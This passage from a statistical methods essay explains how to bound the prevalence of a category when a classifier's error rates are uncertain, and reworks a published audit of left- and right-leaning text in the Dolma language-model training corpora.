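Because s − f is at most one, the assumption implies that B's prevalence is at least 8.5 points higher than A's. The two are actually equal, so the assumption gives the wrong answer to a comparison that the table left unresolved.

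The assumption can be tested when there are at least three groups and the classifier gives scores. The auditor sorts documents into three or more score bands and calculates how much each band's share differs between groups A and B, and between A and a third group, C. If the groups share the same distribution of scores within each category, the ratio of the two differences must be the same in every band, apart from sampling error. A clear difference between the ratios refutes the assumption. Yes-or-no labels cannot test the assumption, because a classifier with s = 1 and f = 0 would be compatible with any raw counts.

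Agreement between repeated measurements is another substitute for known error rates. Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff (2010), in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*, derive bounds from the raw count and Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

lowest prevalence = q/(q + (1 − q)/κ)

highest prevalence = q/(q + κ(1 − q))

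In dental examinations of Belgian children, examiners found tooth decay in 11.8% of six-year-olds, and κ was 0.577. With these values, the formula gives a true prevalence between 7.2% and 18.8%. It requires both raters to have the same s and f and to make unrelated mistakes among children of the same true status.

Language models are unlikely to meet the second condition. Suppose true prevalence in the dialect is 5%, and an auditor runs one model with two different prompts, gets a raw count of 14.4% both times and finds κ = 0.8. The formula gives bounds of 11.9% and 17.4%, which exclude the true value. The two runs agree mainly because they make the same mistakes, but the formula assumes that agreement reflects accuracy.

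Kunz and colleagues point out that two unrelated measurements in each of two populations would determine prevalence exactly if the error rates were the same in both populations. Using this method for dialects would mean assuming both that the measurements are unrelated and that the error rates are the same across dialects, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### When the bounds are too wide

The range of 3.5% to 25.8% for the dialect is wide, but it is useful because it shows what the available data can establish. Venkataramani and colleagues defend their own wide bounds on disease risks in the same way. A single number would be easier to use, but the auditor would have to get it from an assumption stronger than the evidence supports.

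A common alternative is to list the estimates from several assumed sets of error rates. Manski and Molinari object that often none of these assumptions is realistic. In the running example, correcting B with A's rates gives 15.9%, and using the pooled rates gives 15.2%. Both estimates are about three times the true value, but their close agreement would reassure a reader.

Wide bounds also help the auditor decide which labels to buy. Suppose people label a random sample of the flagged dialect documents and find that 20.8% belong to the category. The correctly flagged documents then make up 0.144 × 20.8% = 3.0% of the dialect. That share equals s_B times B's prevalence, so

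prevalence in B = 3.0%/s_B

If s_B is between 0.5 and 0.8, prevalence in group B is between 3.75% and 6.0%, ignoring sampling error. These bounds are 2.25 points apart, down from more than 22, and hold without any assumption about f_B. Prevalence in B could still be higher or lower than in A, but the two differ by at most 1.25 points.

Precision is safe to use here because it is measured on the dialect documents themselves. Estimating it also takes fewer labels than measuring s_B, because positives are far more common among flagged documents.

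If no labels are available, the auditor can assume a limit on how far B's error rates differ from A's. Venkataramani and colleagues recommend such *bounded-variation assumptions* for their own problem. A's rates are s = 0.80 and f = 0.02. If B's rates are each within 5 points of A's, B's prevalence is between 9.5% and 19.2%. The range widens to 3.1% to 20.6% for a limit of 10 points, and to 0% to 24% for a limit of 20 points.

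### Where the ranges come from

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the ranges, and the bounds can be relied on only if those ranges include the true error rates. If the auditor in the running example had assumed that f_B was at most 0.10 instead of 0.12, the lower bound would have risen from 3.5% to 6.3%. The bounds would then have excluded the true 5%, and the auditor would have concluded that the attitude was more common in the dialect.

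Choosing a range is still less demanding than choosing the single value that every adjusted count requires. Obradović makes this point about medical tests, where researchers routinely assume that the reference test is perfect. He suggests drawing ranges from laboratory samples, studies that use other methods, and experience with patients whose condition later became clear. He adds that researchers shouldn't use a test as a reference if nothing credible is known about it. Likewise, an auditor should avoid counting with a classifier whose performance in a dialect is completely unknown.

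For dialects, a set of matched texts is the nearest equivalent to a laboratory sample. Kim, Choi and Kim tested image-prompt filters on six varieties of English, including the standard one. Suppose an auditor uses the lowest and highest error rates from those six as the range for a seventh variety, in which 5% of prompts are toxic.

| | NSFW-T | OpenAI Moderation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of s across the six varieties | 69.4–88.1% | 25.4–30.0% |
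| Range of f across the six varieties | 8.0–43.8% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Assumed true rates in the seventh (s, f) | 74%, 20% | 28%, 0.2% |
| Raw count in the seventh | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Bounds on its prevalence | 0–23.9% | 4.3–5.9% |

OpenAI's service gives much narrower bounds because its error rates hardly differ between the six varieties. An auditor who expects to rely on bounds should therefore choose a classifier whose error rates are stable across varieties.

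The auditor should widen these ranges, because six varieties can't show how extreme a seventh might be and the harmless prompts in that test were only photo captions. How much to widen them is a judgement, but readers can see it and recompute the bounds with their own values.

### Priors on the error rates

Instead of ranges for s and f, an auditor can use probability distributions that describe which values are more likely. In Bayesian statistics, such a distribution is a *prior*, and the result is a probability distribution for prevalence. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which recommends a different correction, notes that a Bayesian approach may be more flexible and better at expressing uncertainty, but is more complex.

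A simple form of Bayesian bias analysis takes four steps:

1. Draw a value of s_B and a value of f_B from their priors.
2. Discard the pair if the raw count doesn't lie between the two values.
3. Calculate the adjusted count from the pair.
4. Repeat many times and summarise the results.

A full Bayesian model would add a prior on prevalence and weight the draws accordingly.

If we treat all values within the ranges in the last row of the running example's table (0.5 to 0.8 for s_B and 0.02 to 0.12 for f_B) as equally likely, the average estimate for B is 12.8%, and 95% of the draws give estimates between 4.7% and 22.5%. In 96.5% of the draws, estimated prevalence in B is higher than the 5% in A.

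The bounds computed from the same ranges did not show whether B was above A. The near certainty comes from the seemingly neutral assumption that all values of f_B are equally likely, which makes values close to the true 0.12 improbable. If the auditor instead spread f_B evenly between 0.10 and 0.12, the share of draws with B above A would fall to 82.5%.

Classifying more documents would not resolve the disagreement between the two priors. A larger corpus gives a more exact raw count, but many pairs of s_B and f_B would still be compatible with it. Part of the prior's influence therefore remains however large the corpus is, whereas in most statistical problems it fades as data accumulate. Human labels from the dialect would reduce that influence because they provide evidence about the error rates.

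A prior is easier to defend when it rests on measurements, such as error rates from many dialects that plausibly resemble the new one. With a prior, the auditor can combine uncertainty about error rates with sampling error in a single interval, and can calculate the average outcome of each option for a decision-maker. If there are no measurements to base a prior on, the auditor has no good reason to prefer one shape of prior to another, and the bounds are safer to publish.

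Stoye mentions a compromise from robust Bayesian analysis, which uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers they give. With the two priors above, the auditor would report an 82.5% to 96.5% probability that prevalence is higher in the dialect. Adding more priors to the set can only widen that range. If the set contains every prior on the assumed ranges that agrees with the raw count, the average estimate can fall anywhere from 3.5% to 25.8%, the same range as the bounds.

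## Reporting the result, worked through on a published political audit

Readers need to see which parts of an audit's result come from the data and which from the auditor's chosen assumptions. The audit of political leaning by Ceron and colleagues is a good one to rework because its sampling is careful, it reports its classifier's error rates, and its conclusion that language models learn from more left-leaning than right-leaning text is of wide interest.

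### How the audit counted

The 2026 revision includes Dolma 3, the corpus behind the OLMo 3 language models. Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which reads through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of selection. They left out datasets of program code and removed documents that a language classifier labeled as non-English. That classifier also makes mistakes, and if it labels documents in a dialect as foreign, the audit loses them before anyone looks for political content.

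Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, neutral or right. The prompt listed vocabulary, policy positions and the choice of what to cover as factors to consider. "Left" meant a clear bias towards Democratic or progressive viewpoints, and "right" a clear bias towards Republican or conservative ones. Everything else counted as neutral, including documents with no political content.

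The models labelled 3.84% of the sampled documents left and 2.17% right, a ratio of 1.77 with an interval from 1.73 to 1.82. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same documents and recalculates the ratio. Each document keeps its label even if the label is wrong, so the interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling, which is very small with about 474,000 documents.

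An earlier version of the audit checked the sampling by drawing 100,000 and then 200,000 documents from the previous Dolma corpus. The left share was 4.1% in the first sample and 4.3% in the second, and the right share was 1.5% and 1.6%. This is good evidence that the samples were large enough, but not that the labels were correct, because the same classifier made the same kinds of mistakes in both samples.

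The team validated the labels on two sets of documents. The first consists of articles published in 2019 by 94 of the most visited American news outlets. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third settled their disagreements. This produced 1,148 left-leaning, 627 right-leaning and 2,659 neutral articles. The team kept 1,148 of the neutral articles for validation. The second set comes from 200 Dolma documents that annotators had labelled for their positions on eight policy issues. It includes only documents whose positions were all left-leaning or all right-leaning.

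The recall for each category, meaning the share of its documents that the classifier labelled correctly, was:

| True category | News articles | Web documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 0.86 | Not measured |

The recall measured on web documents probably overstates recall on political writing in general, because a document that takes the left-wing side on every issue it mentions is easier to recognise than one that mixes positions. The 200 documents were also not typical of the corpus, since 68 of them took a side on a single issue, while the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political at all. If anyone used a classifier to find political documents for the set, it would contain too few of the documents that classifiers tend to miss, which would raise the measured recall further.

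Ceron and colleagues explain that the web set has no neutral documents because a text that takes no position on the eight issues may still express an ideology. They also acknowledge that their neutral category mixes centrist writing with non-political text. They write that it would have been better to filter out the non-political text first, but they had no data to train and test a reliable classifier for that. These are fair reasons, but as a result nobody has measured how often the classifier labels a neutral web page left or right, and neutral pages make up most of the corpus.

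### Why the news error rates cannot hold in the corpus

The corrections and bounds from here on are a reanalysis of the published figures and do not appear in the audit.

A neutral recall of 0.86 means that the classifier labelled 14% of neutral news articles left or right. Left-leaning and right-leaning articles got a political label far more often. If these rates held in Dolma 3, the classifier would give a political label to at least 14% of documents there, whatever their true mix, but it did so for only 6.01%. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the margin of error on the 14% is about two percentage points.

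So the classifier must mislabel at most 6.01% of the neutral documents in the corpus, a lower rate than in the news data. An auditor who uses the news error rates in the adjusted count gets a negative estimate of the amount of political text.

The earlier version of the audit has the same problem in a more extreme form, and it gives enough detail for the full calculation. Its classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled news articles as follows:

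| Classifier's label | Truly left | Truly right | Truly neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 66.6% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| Right | 1.4% | 66.4% | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 32% | 28% | 80.4% |

In the previous Dolma corpus, the same classifier labelled 4.3% of documents left and 1.5% right. Inverting the matrix gives −20% left, −8% right and 128% neutral.

The topics of the neutral documents suggest the reason. Ceron and colleagues took 5,000 documents labelled neutral from each of six datasets and grouped them by topic. The largest clusters held casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic problems. Only one of the 20 largest clusters was plainly political. It covered government and elections and held 658 of the 30,000 documents. A neutral news article may well report on a party or a court ruling, so it is easy to mistake for a partisan one, unlike an arithmetic problem.

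### Correcting for missed documents alone

Recall is the only error rate the audit measured on web text, so an auditor might correct for recall alone. Using the recall measured on news, the left share becomes 3.84%/0.59 = 6.5% and the right share 2.17%/0.75 = 2.9%, a ratio of 2.25. Using the recall measured on web text, the shares are 4.7% and 2.4%, a ratio of 1.94. Both ratios are above the published 1.77 because the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both validation sets.

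Neither figure lies in the published interval of 1.73 to 1.82. The range from 1.9 to 2.3 is too narrow to serve as bounds, because it holds only if both recalls come from the same validation set. Dolma 3 contains news, blogs, forums and other kinds of source, and its left-leaning and right-leaning documents may come from different ones. If left recall is between 0.59 and 0.81 and right recall is between 0.75 and 0.89, the ratio is between 1.6 and 2.7.

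All of these figures also depend on the assumption that every document labeled left or right really has that leaning. Because neutral text makes up over 90% of the corpus, mislabeling a small share of it as left or right can change the ratio more than any plausible error in recall.

### How many false labels would overturn the conclusion

A *breakdown value* is the smallest departure from an assumption at which a reported conclusion no longer follows. Here the conclusion is that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, and the assumption is that the classifier never labels a neutral document left.

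The breakdown value is the rate of false left labels at which the two true shares would be equal. We calculate it using the news recalls, assuming for now that the classifier never labels a neutral document right and never confuses left with right.

1. The right share is 2.17%/0.75 = 2.89%.
2. If the left share is also 2.89%, the classifier correctly labels 0.59 × 2.89% = 1.71% of the corpus left.
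3. It labelled 3.84% left, so the other 2.13% must be neutral documents with a false label.
4. Neutral documents make up 100% − 2 × 2.89% = 94.2% of the corpus, so the rate of false left labels is 2.13/94.2 = 2.3%.

The breakdown value is 2.0% with the web recalls and 1.6% with the least favourable mixture of the two sets (left recall 0.81, right recall 0.75). Confusion between left and right matters less. If it occurred as often as it did with Llama 3.1 on news, the first breakdown value would fall from 2.3% to 2.1%.

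False right labels work in the other direction. The table gives the corrected ratio for several combinations.

| Neutral documents labelled left | Neutral documents labelled right | Ratio with news recalls | Ratio with web recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 1% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
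| 3% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the classifier mislabels neutral documents as left and as right at equal rates, correcting for those errors raises the ratio, because it removes a larger share of the smaller category. The conclusion would be overturned only if the classifier mislabeled neutral documents as left more often than as right, by about two percentage points.

Llama 3.1 did have such a tilt on neutral news, labelling 14.1% left and 5.5% right. The new classifiers may split their 14% differently, and that split should come from the confusion matrix for the classifier in use. But the old figures allow a rough test. Suppose that some neutral documents in Dolma 3 resemble neutral news and get false labels at Llama's rates, while the rest get none. If 10% of the neutral documents resemble neutral news, the corrected ratio is 1.9 with the news recalls. The ratio falls to 1 when that share reaches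 about 22%.

22% seems high given how little of the neutral text is about politics, so the direction of the imbalance is probably right. Its size is far less certain than an interval from 1.73 to 1.82 suggests, and the true ratio could easily be higher than the published ratio.

That judgement could be wrong if false labels arise in other ways. In Dolma 3, some topics were prominent only among documents labelled left, including gender stereotypes, racism, gay rights and affordable housing. An explanatory page on any of these may take no side. The prompt also lists "estate tax" as a left-leaning term because conservatives say "death tax", but "estate tax" is the legal name in the United States, and accountants use it routinely.

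A breakdown value is easier to judge when restated as the share of labels that would be wrong. At a false left rate of 2.3%, about 56% of documents labelled left would be neutral, while every document labelled right would be right-leaning. Stoye does something similar for infection tests by reporting the negative predictive value that each assumption implies.

This also suggests a cheap way to test the conclusion. Write p for precision, the share of documents with a given label that really have that leaning. Then

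true ratio = raw ratio × (p for left / p for right) × (recall for right / recall for left)

The equation is exact and does not involve the rate of false labels among neutral documents. If both labels have the same precision, the ratio is 1.94 or 2.25, as before. The conclusion fails only if the precision of "left" is less than 0.44 times that of "right" with the news recalls, 0.51 times with the web recalls, or 0.61 times with the least favourable mixture.

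If people read 200 random documents labeled left and 200 labeled right, and confirmed 160 and 170 of them respectively, the corrected ratio would be 1.83 with the web recalls and 2.12 with the news recalls. Sampling error in these 400 labels would extend the range to roughly 1.7 to 2.3. Reading 400 documents is a modest task compared with having two models label 474,000, and it would remove most of the doubt about false labels.

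### How independent is the check by news outlet?

Ceron and colleagues also looked for the imbalance using a method they describe as classifier-free. They called a news outlet left-leaning if more of its articles in the news validation set were left than right, ignoring neutral ones, and right-leaning otherwise. This gave 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets. They matched the web addresses of documents in the training data to these outlets and compared the left-leaning and right-leaning shares.

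Counting by publisher is sensible because it doesn't depend on how a model reads each page. But to focus on political content, the audit counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. If the classifier mistakes a left-leaning outlet's neutral report on a hurricane for partisan writing, the check counts the report as another left-leaning document and appears to confirm the mistake.

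The check guards against confusion between left and right, because it takes the side from the outlet rather than the label. But this confusion was rare on news in the earlier version of the audit (1.4% of left-leaning and 5.6% of right-leaning articles), and it barely affects the ratio. The check does not guard against false labels on neutral text, which matter more.

The list of outlets also skews left. If each of the 94 outlets supplied the same number of selected documents, documents from left-leaning outlets would outnumber the others by 3.7 to 1. An excess of left-leaning outlets in the corpus may partly reflect which outlets were popular enough to be listed.

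News outlets also don't represent the rest of the political text. In the previous Dolma corpus, blogs among the 25 largest sources supplied 17% of the documents labelled right and 12% of those labelled left. Highly ranked news outlets supplied 7% and 11%, respectively. Counting only news outlets would therefore miss more of the right-leaning writing than of the left-leaning writing.

A more independent check would count every document from each outlet, however the classifier labeled it. That would avoid the classifier's errors but would include recipes and football scores from left-leaning newspapers. It would therefore measure where the text comes from, but not how much of it leans left.

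### Comparisons that the figures do not support

When categories are rare, even a ratio far from 1 may not be robust. In the earlier version of the audit, the greatest imbalance was in a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer trains a model on example conversations. Llama 3.1 labelled 2,863 of the dataset's 193,447 documents left and 242 right, a ratio of almost 12. The ratio in the previous Dolma corpus was 2.8.

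With the classifier's recall of 0.66 for both sides and no false right labels, the breakdown value is 2.9% for Dolma and 1.4% for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data's ratio of 12 is therefore easier to overturn than Dolma's ratio of 2.8. The breakdown value depends on the difference between the raw shares, which was 2.7 points in Dolma and less than 1.4 points in the fine-tuning data. An auditor should not rank corpora by these ratios without knowing the false-label rate for each.

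The rate may well differ between the two kinds of data. Much of the fine-tuning data consists of narrow language tasks, which should receive few false labels. But in the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data, one common topic among the documents that the newer classifiers labelled left or right has the keywords "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful". The documents in this topic look like replies in which an assistant declines to produce something offensive. Whether such a reply leans left depends on the definition, and the news articles used for validation contain nothing like it.

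The ratio fell from 2.8 in the Dolma corpus for OLMo 2 to 1.77 in the one for OLMo 3. Both the corpus and the classifier changed, so the fall is not evidence that the newer corpus is more balanced. To separate the two effects, the auditor would have to run one classifier on both corpora and show that its error rates were the same in each.

The earlier version found 4.3% left and 1.5% right in Dolma, 3.9% and 1.5% in the Pile, and 3.0% and 1.3% in RefinedWeb. It concluded that how web text is selected makes little difference to its political content. That may be so, but a classifier that mislabelled a similar small percentage of ordinary web pages in each corpus would also produce similar shares.

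Classifier errors could also affect the audit's reported link between training data and models. The positions that the Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 2 models took on policy issues correlated strongly with those in their training data (r = 0.87). For the training data, the audit scores each issue by how far documents supporting a policy outnumber those opposing it. A classifier that leaned left would raise the score for expanded environmental protection and lower the score for restrictive migration policy. The OLMo 2 models' answers mostly lean left too, so such an error could make the correlation look stronger than it is.

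Comparisons between communities have the least support. The audit gives no error rates by dialect, country or religion. Its prompt describes American party politics, but Indian politics is among the main topics on both sides in the Pile, with keywords such as "Modi" and "BJP". It is unclear what the prompt's definitions should mean for Indian politics, and even less clear how often the classifier applies them correctly.

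Religious writing could matter even more. In Dolma 3, a topic with the keywords "god", "jesus", "church" and "bible" was among the 20 largest for documents labelled right but not for those labelled left. Some of those documents surely argue for conservative policies, but others may be sermons or Bible studies with no political message. If devotional text made up 5% of the corpus and the classifier wrongly labelled a fifth of it right, those errors would account for almost half of all right labels. The true ratio would then be much higher than the published one, and a corpus with fewer sermons would appear further left.

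### Confidence intervals for bounds

Bounds estimated from a sample have sampling error at both ends. The usual interval extends each end outward by a 95% margin of error, 1.96 standard errors, and is designed to contain the entire range between the bounds. Imbens and Manski (2004) showed in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a narrower interval is enough to contain the true value 95% of the time.

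They reason that the true value can be close to only one end of a wide range. If it is near the upper bound, the interval will miss it only when the estimate of that bound is too low. The whole 5% risk can therefore go to one side, which requires 1.645 standard errors. Nobody knows which end the true value is near, so the auditor uses 1.645 at both.

This argument fails when the range is narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and the interval can miss it on either side. At zero width, 1.645 standard errors would give only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier C that depends on the width:

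Φ(C + width/larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.96 when the range has zero width and approaches 1.645 as it widens.

Suppose people read 100 random documents from Dolma 3 that the classifier labelled left, and 80 really lean left. The true left share is then 3.84% × 0.80 divided by the left recall. If that recall is between 0.59 and 0.81, the bounds are 3.8% and 5.2%. The standard error of the 80% is 4 points, so the standard errors of the bounds are 0.19 and 0.26 points. The distance between the bounds is more than five times the larger standard error, so C is 1.645 and the interval runs from 3.5% to 5.6%. With 1.96, it would run from 3.4% to 5.7%.

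If the auditor instead knew the recall was between 0.70 and 0.72, the bounds would be 4.27% and 4.39%. That range is only about half as wide as the larger standard error, so C would be 1.76. Using 1.645 here would give coverage of about 93.6% instead of 95%.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this method implicitly requires the estimate of the width to become extremely accurate as the true width approaches zero. The Dolma example meets this condition because both bounds are fixed multiples of the same 80%, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as the two recalls converge.

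The condition can fail when the two bounds come from separate data, such as different validation samples. The estimated upper bound might then even fall below the lower one by chance. For such cases, if the estimated width is below a small threshold, Stoye treats it as zero when calculating the multipliers, which makes the interval more cautious. If the upper bound falls too far below the lower one, his method returns an empty interval, a sign that at least one assumption is probably false. An auditor should report the empty interval rather than swap the bounds.

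Imbens and Manski point out that whether an interval should cover the true value or the whole range depends on its use. Readers of an audit normally want to know the true prevalence, so the narrower interval suits them. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

The choice of interval hardly matters for the audit's own counts, because the standard error of the left share is 0.03 points, while changing the assumptions about recall and false labels moves the estimate by several points. Stoye also treats sampling error as secondary in his analysis of infection rates and leaves it out of the main bounds.

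### What to put in the published result

The raw count should come first, since it is the only figure that will not change when someone revises the assumptions. The sampling error should appear next to it, labeled as such. If an audit reports only "1.77 (1.73–1.82)", most readers will assume that the interval covers every source of error.

The auditor should then state the source of the error rates on a separate line for each group the audit discusses, writing "none" for any group without validation data. The auditor should also give the full confusion matrix as numbers, with the number of documents in each true category, so that others can redo the correction. The auditor can also quickly check whether those error rates could have produced the raw count. In this case the check fails for the news articles, and the auditor should report that as a finding.

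Auditors should list bounds in order, starting with the one that needs the weakest assumption. Readers can then stop at the last assumption they accept and see how much each further one narrows the range. If an audit publishes only the narrowest bounds, readers can't make that choice. The list also shows which measurement would be most useful next. For Dolma 3, a limit on false labels narrows the range far more than a better estimate of recall would.

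The breakdown value needs a direction and a unit. Readers can compare the number in "fails if the classifier labels more than 1.6% of neutral documents left and none right" with their own experience, but they can't check "robust to moderate misclassification." The table ends with a list of comparisons that the data do not support, because readers will otherwise make them.

The sample table below applies this to Dolma 3. Its bounds cover left recall from 0.59 to 0.81 and right recall from 0.75 to 0.89, but don't account for confusion between left and right. The limits on false labels are illustrative because no one has measured false-label rates on web text.

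| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | How many left-leaning documents are there for each right-leaning one? |
| Population | English documents in Dolma 3, without its code datasets |
| Definition | Clear bias towards one side of American party politics; everything else counts as neutral |
| Raw count | 3.84% left, 2.17% right, 93.99% neutral; ratio 1.77 |
| Sampling error only | Ratio 1.73–1.82, from about 474,000 documents |
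| Validation on American news, 2019 | Recall 0.59 for left (1,148 articles), 0.75 for right (627), 0.86 for neutral (1,148) |
| Validation on web documents | Recall 0.81 for left, 0.89 for right; none for neutral documents |
| Validation by dialect, country or religion | None |
| Could the news error rates have produced the raw count? | No: they imply political labels on at least 14% of documents, and the classifier gave them to 6.01% |
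| Ratio with no limit on false labels | Any value |
| Ratio if at most 2% of neutral documents get a false left label and at most 2% a false right label | 0.8–19 |
| Ratio if each rate is at most 1% | 1.2–4.6 (1.2–4.8 with sampling error) |
| Ratio if each rate is at most 0.5% | 1.4–3.4 |
| Ratio if there are no false labels | 1.6–2.7 |
| Breakdown value for "more left than right" | 1.6% of neutral documents labelled left and none labelled right |
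| Comparisons not supported | Between Dolma 3 and the earlier Dolma; between pre-training and fine-tuning data; between dialects, countries or religious communities |
| Most useful next step | Have people read random samples of the documents labelled left and right, and report precision for each |
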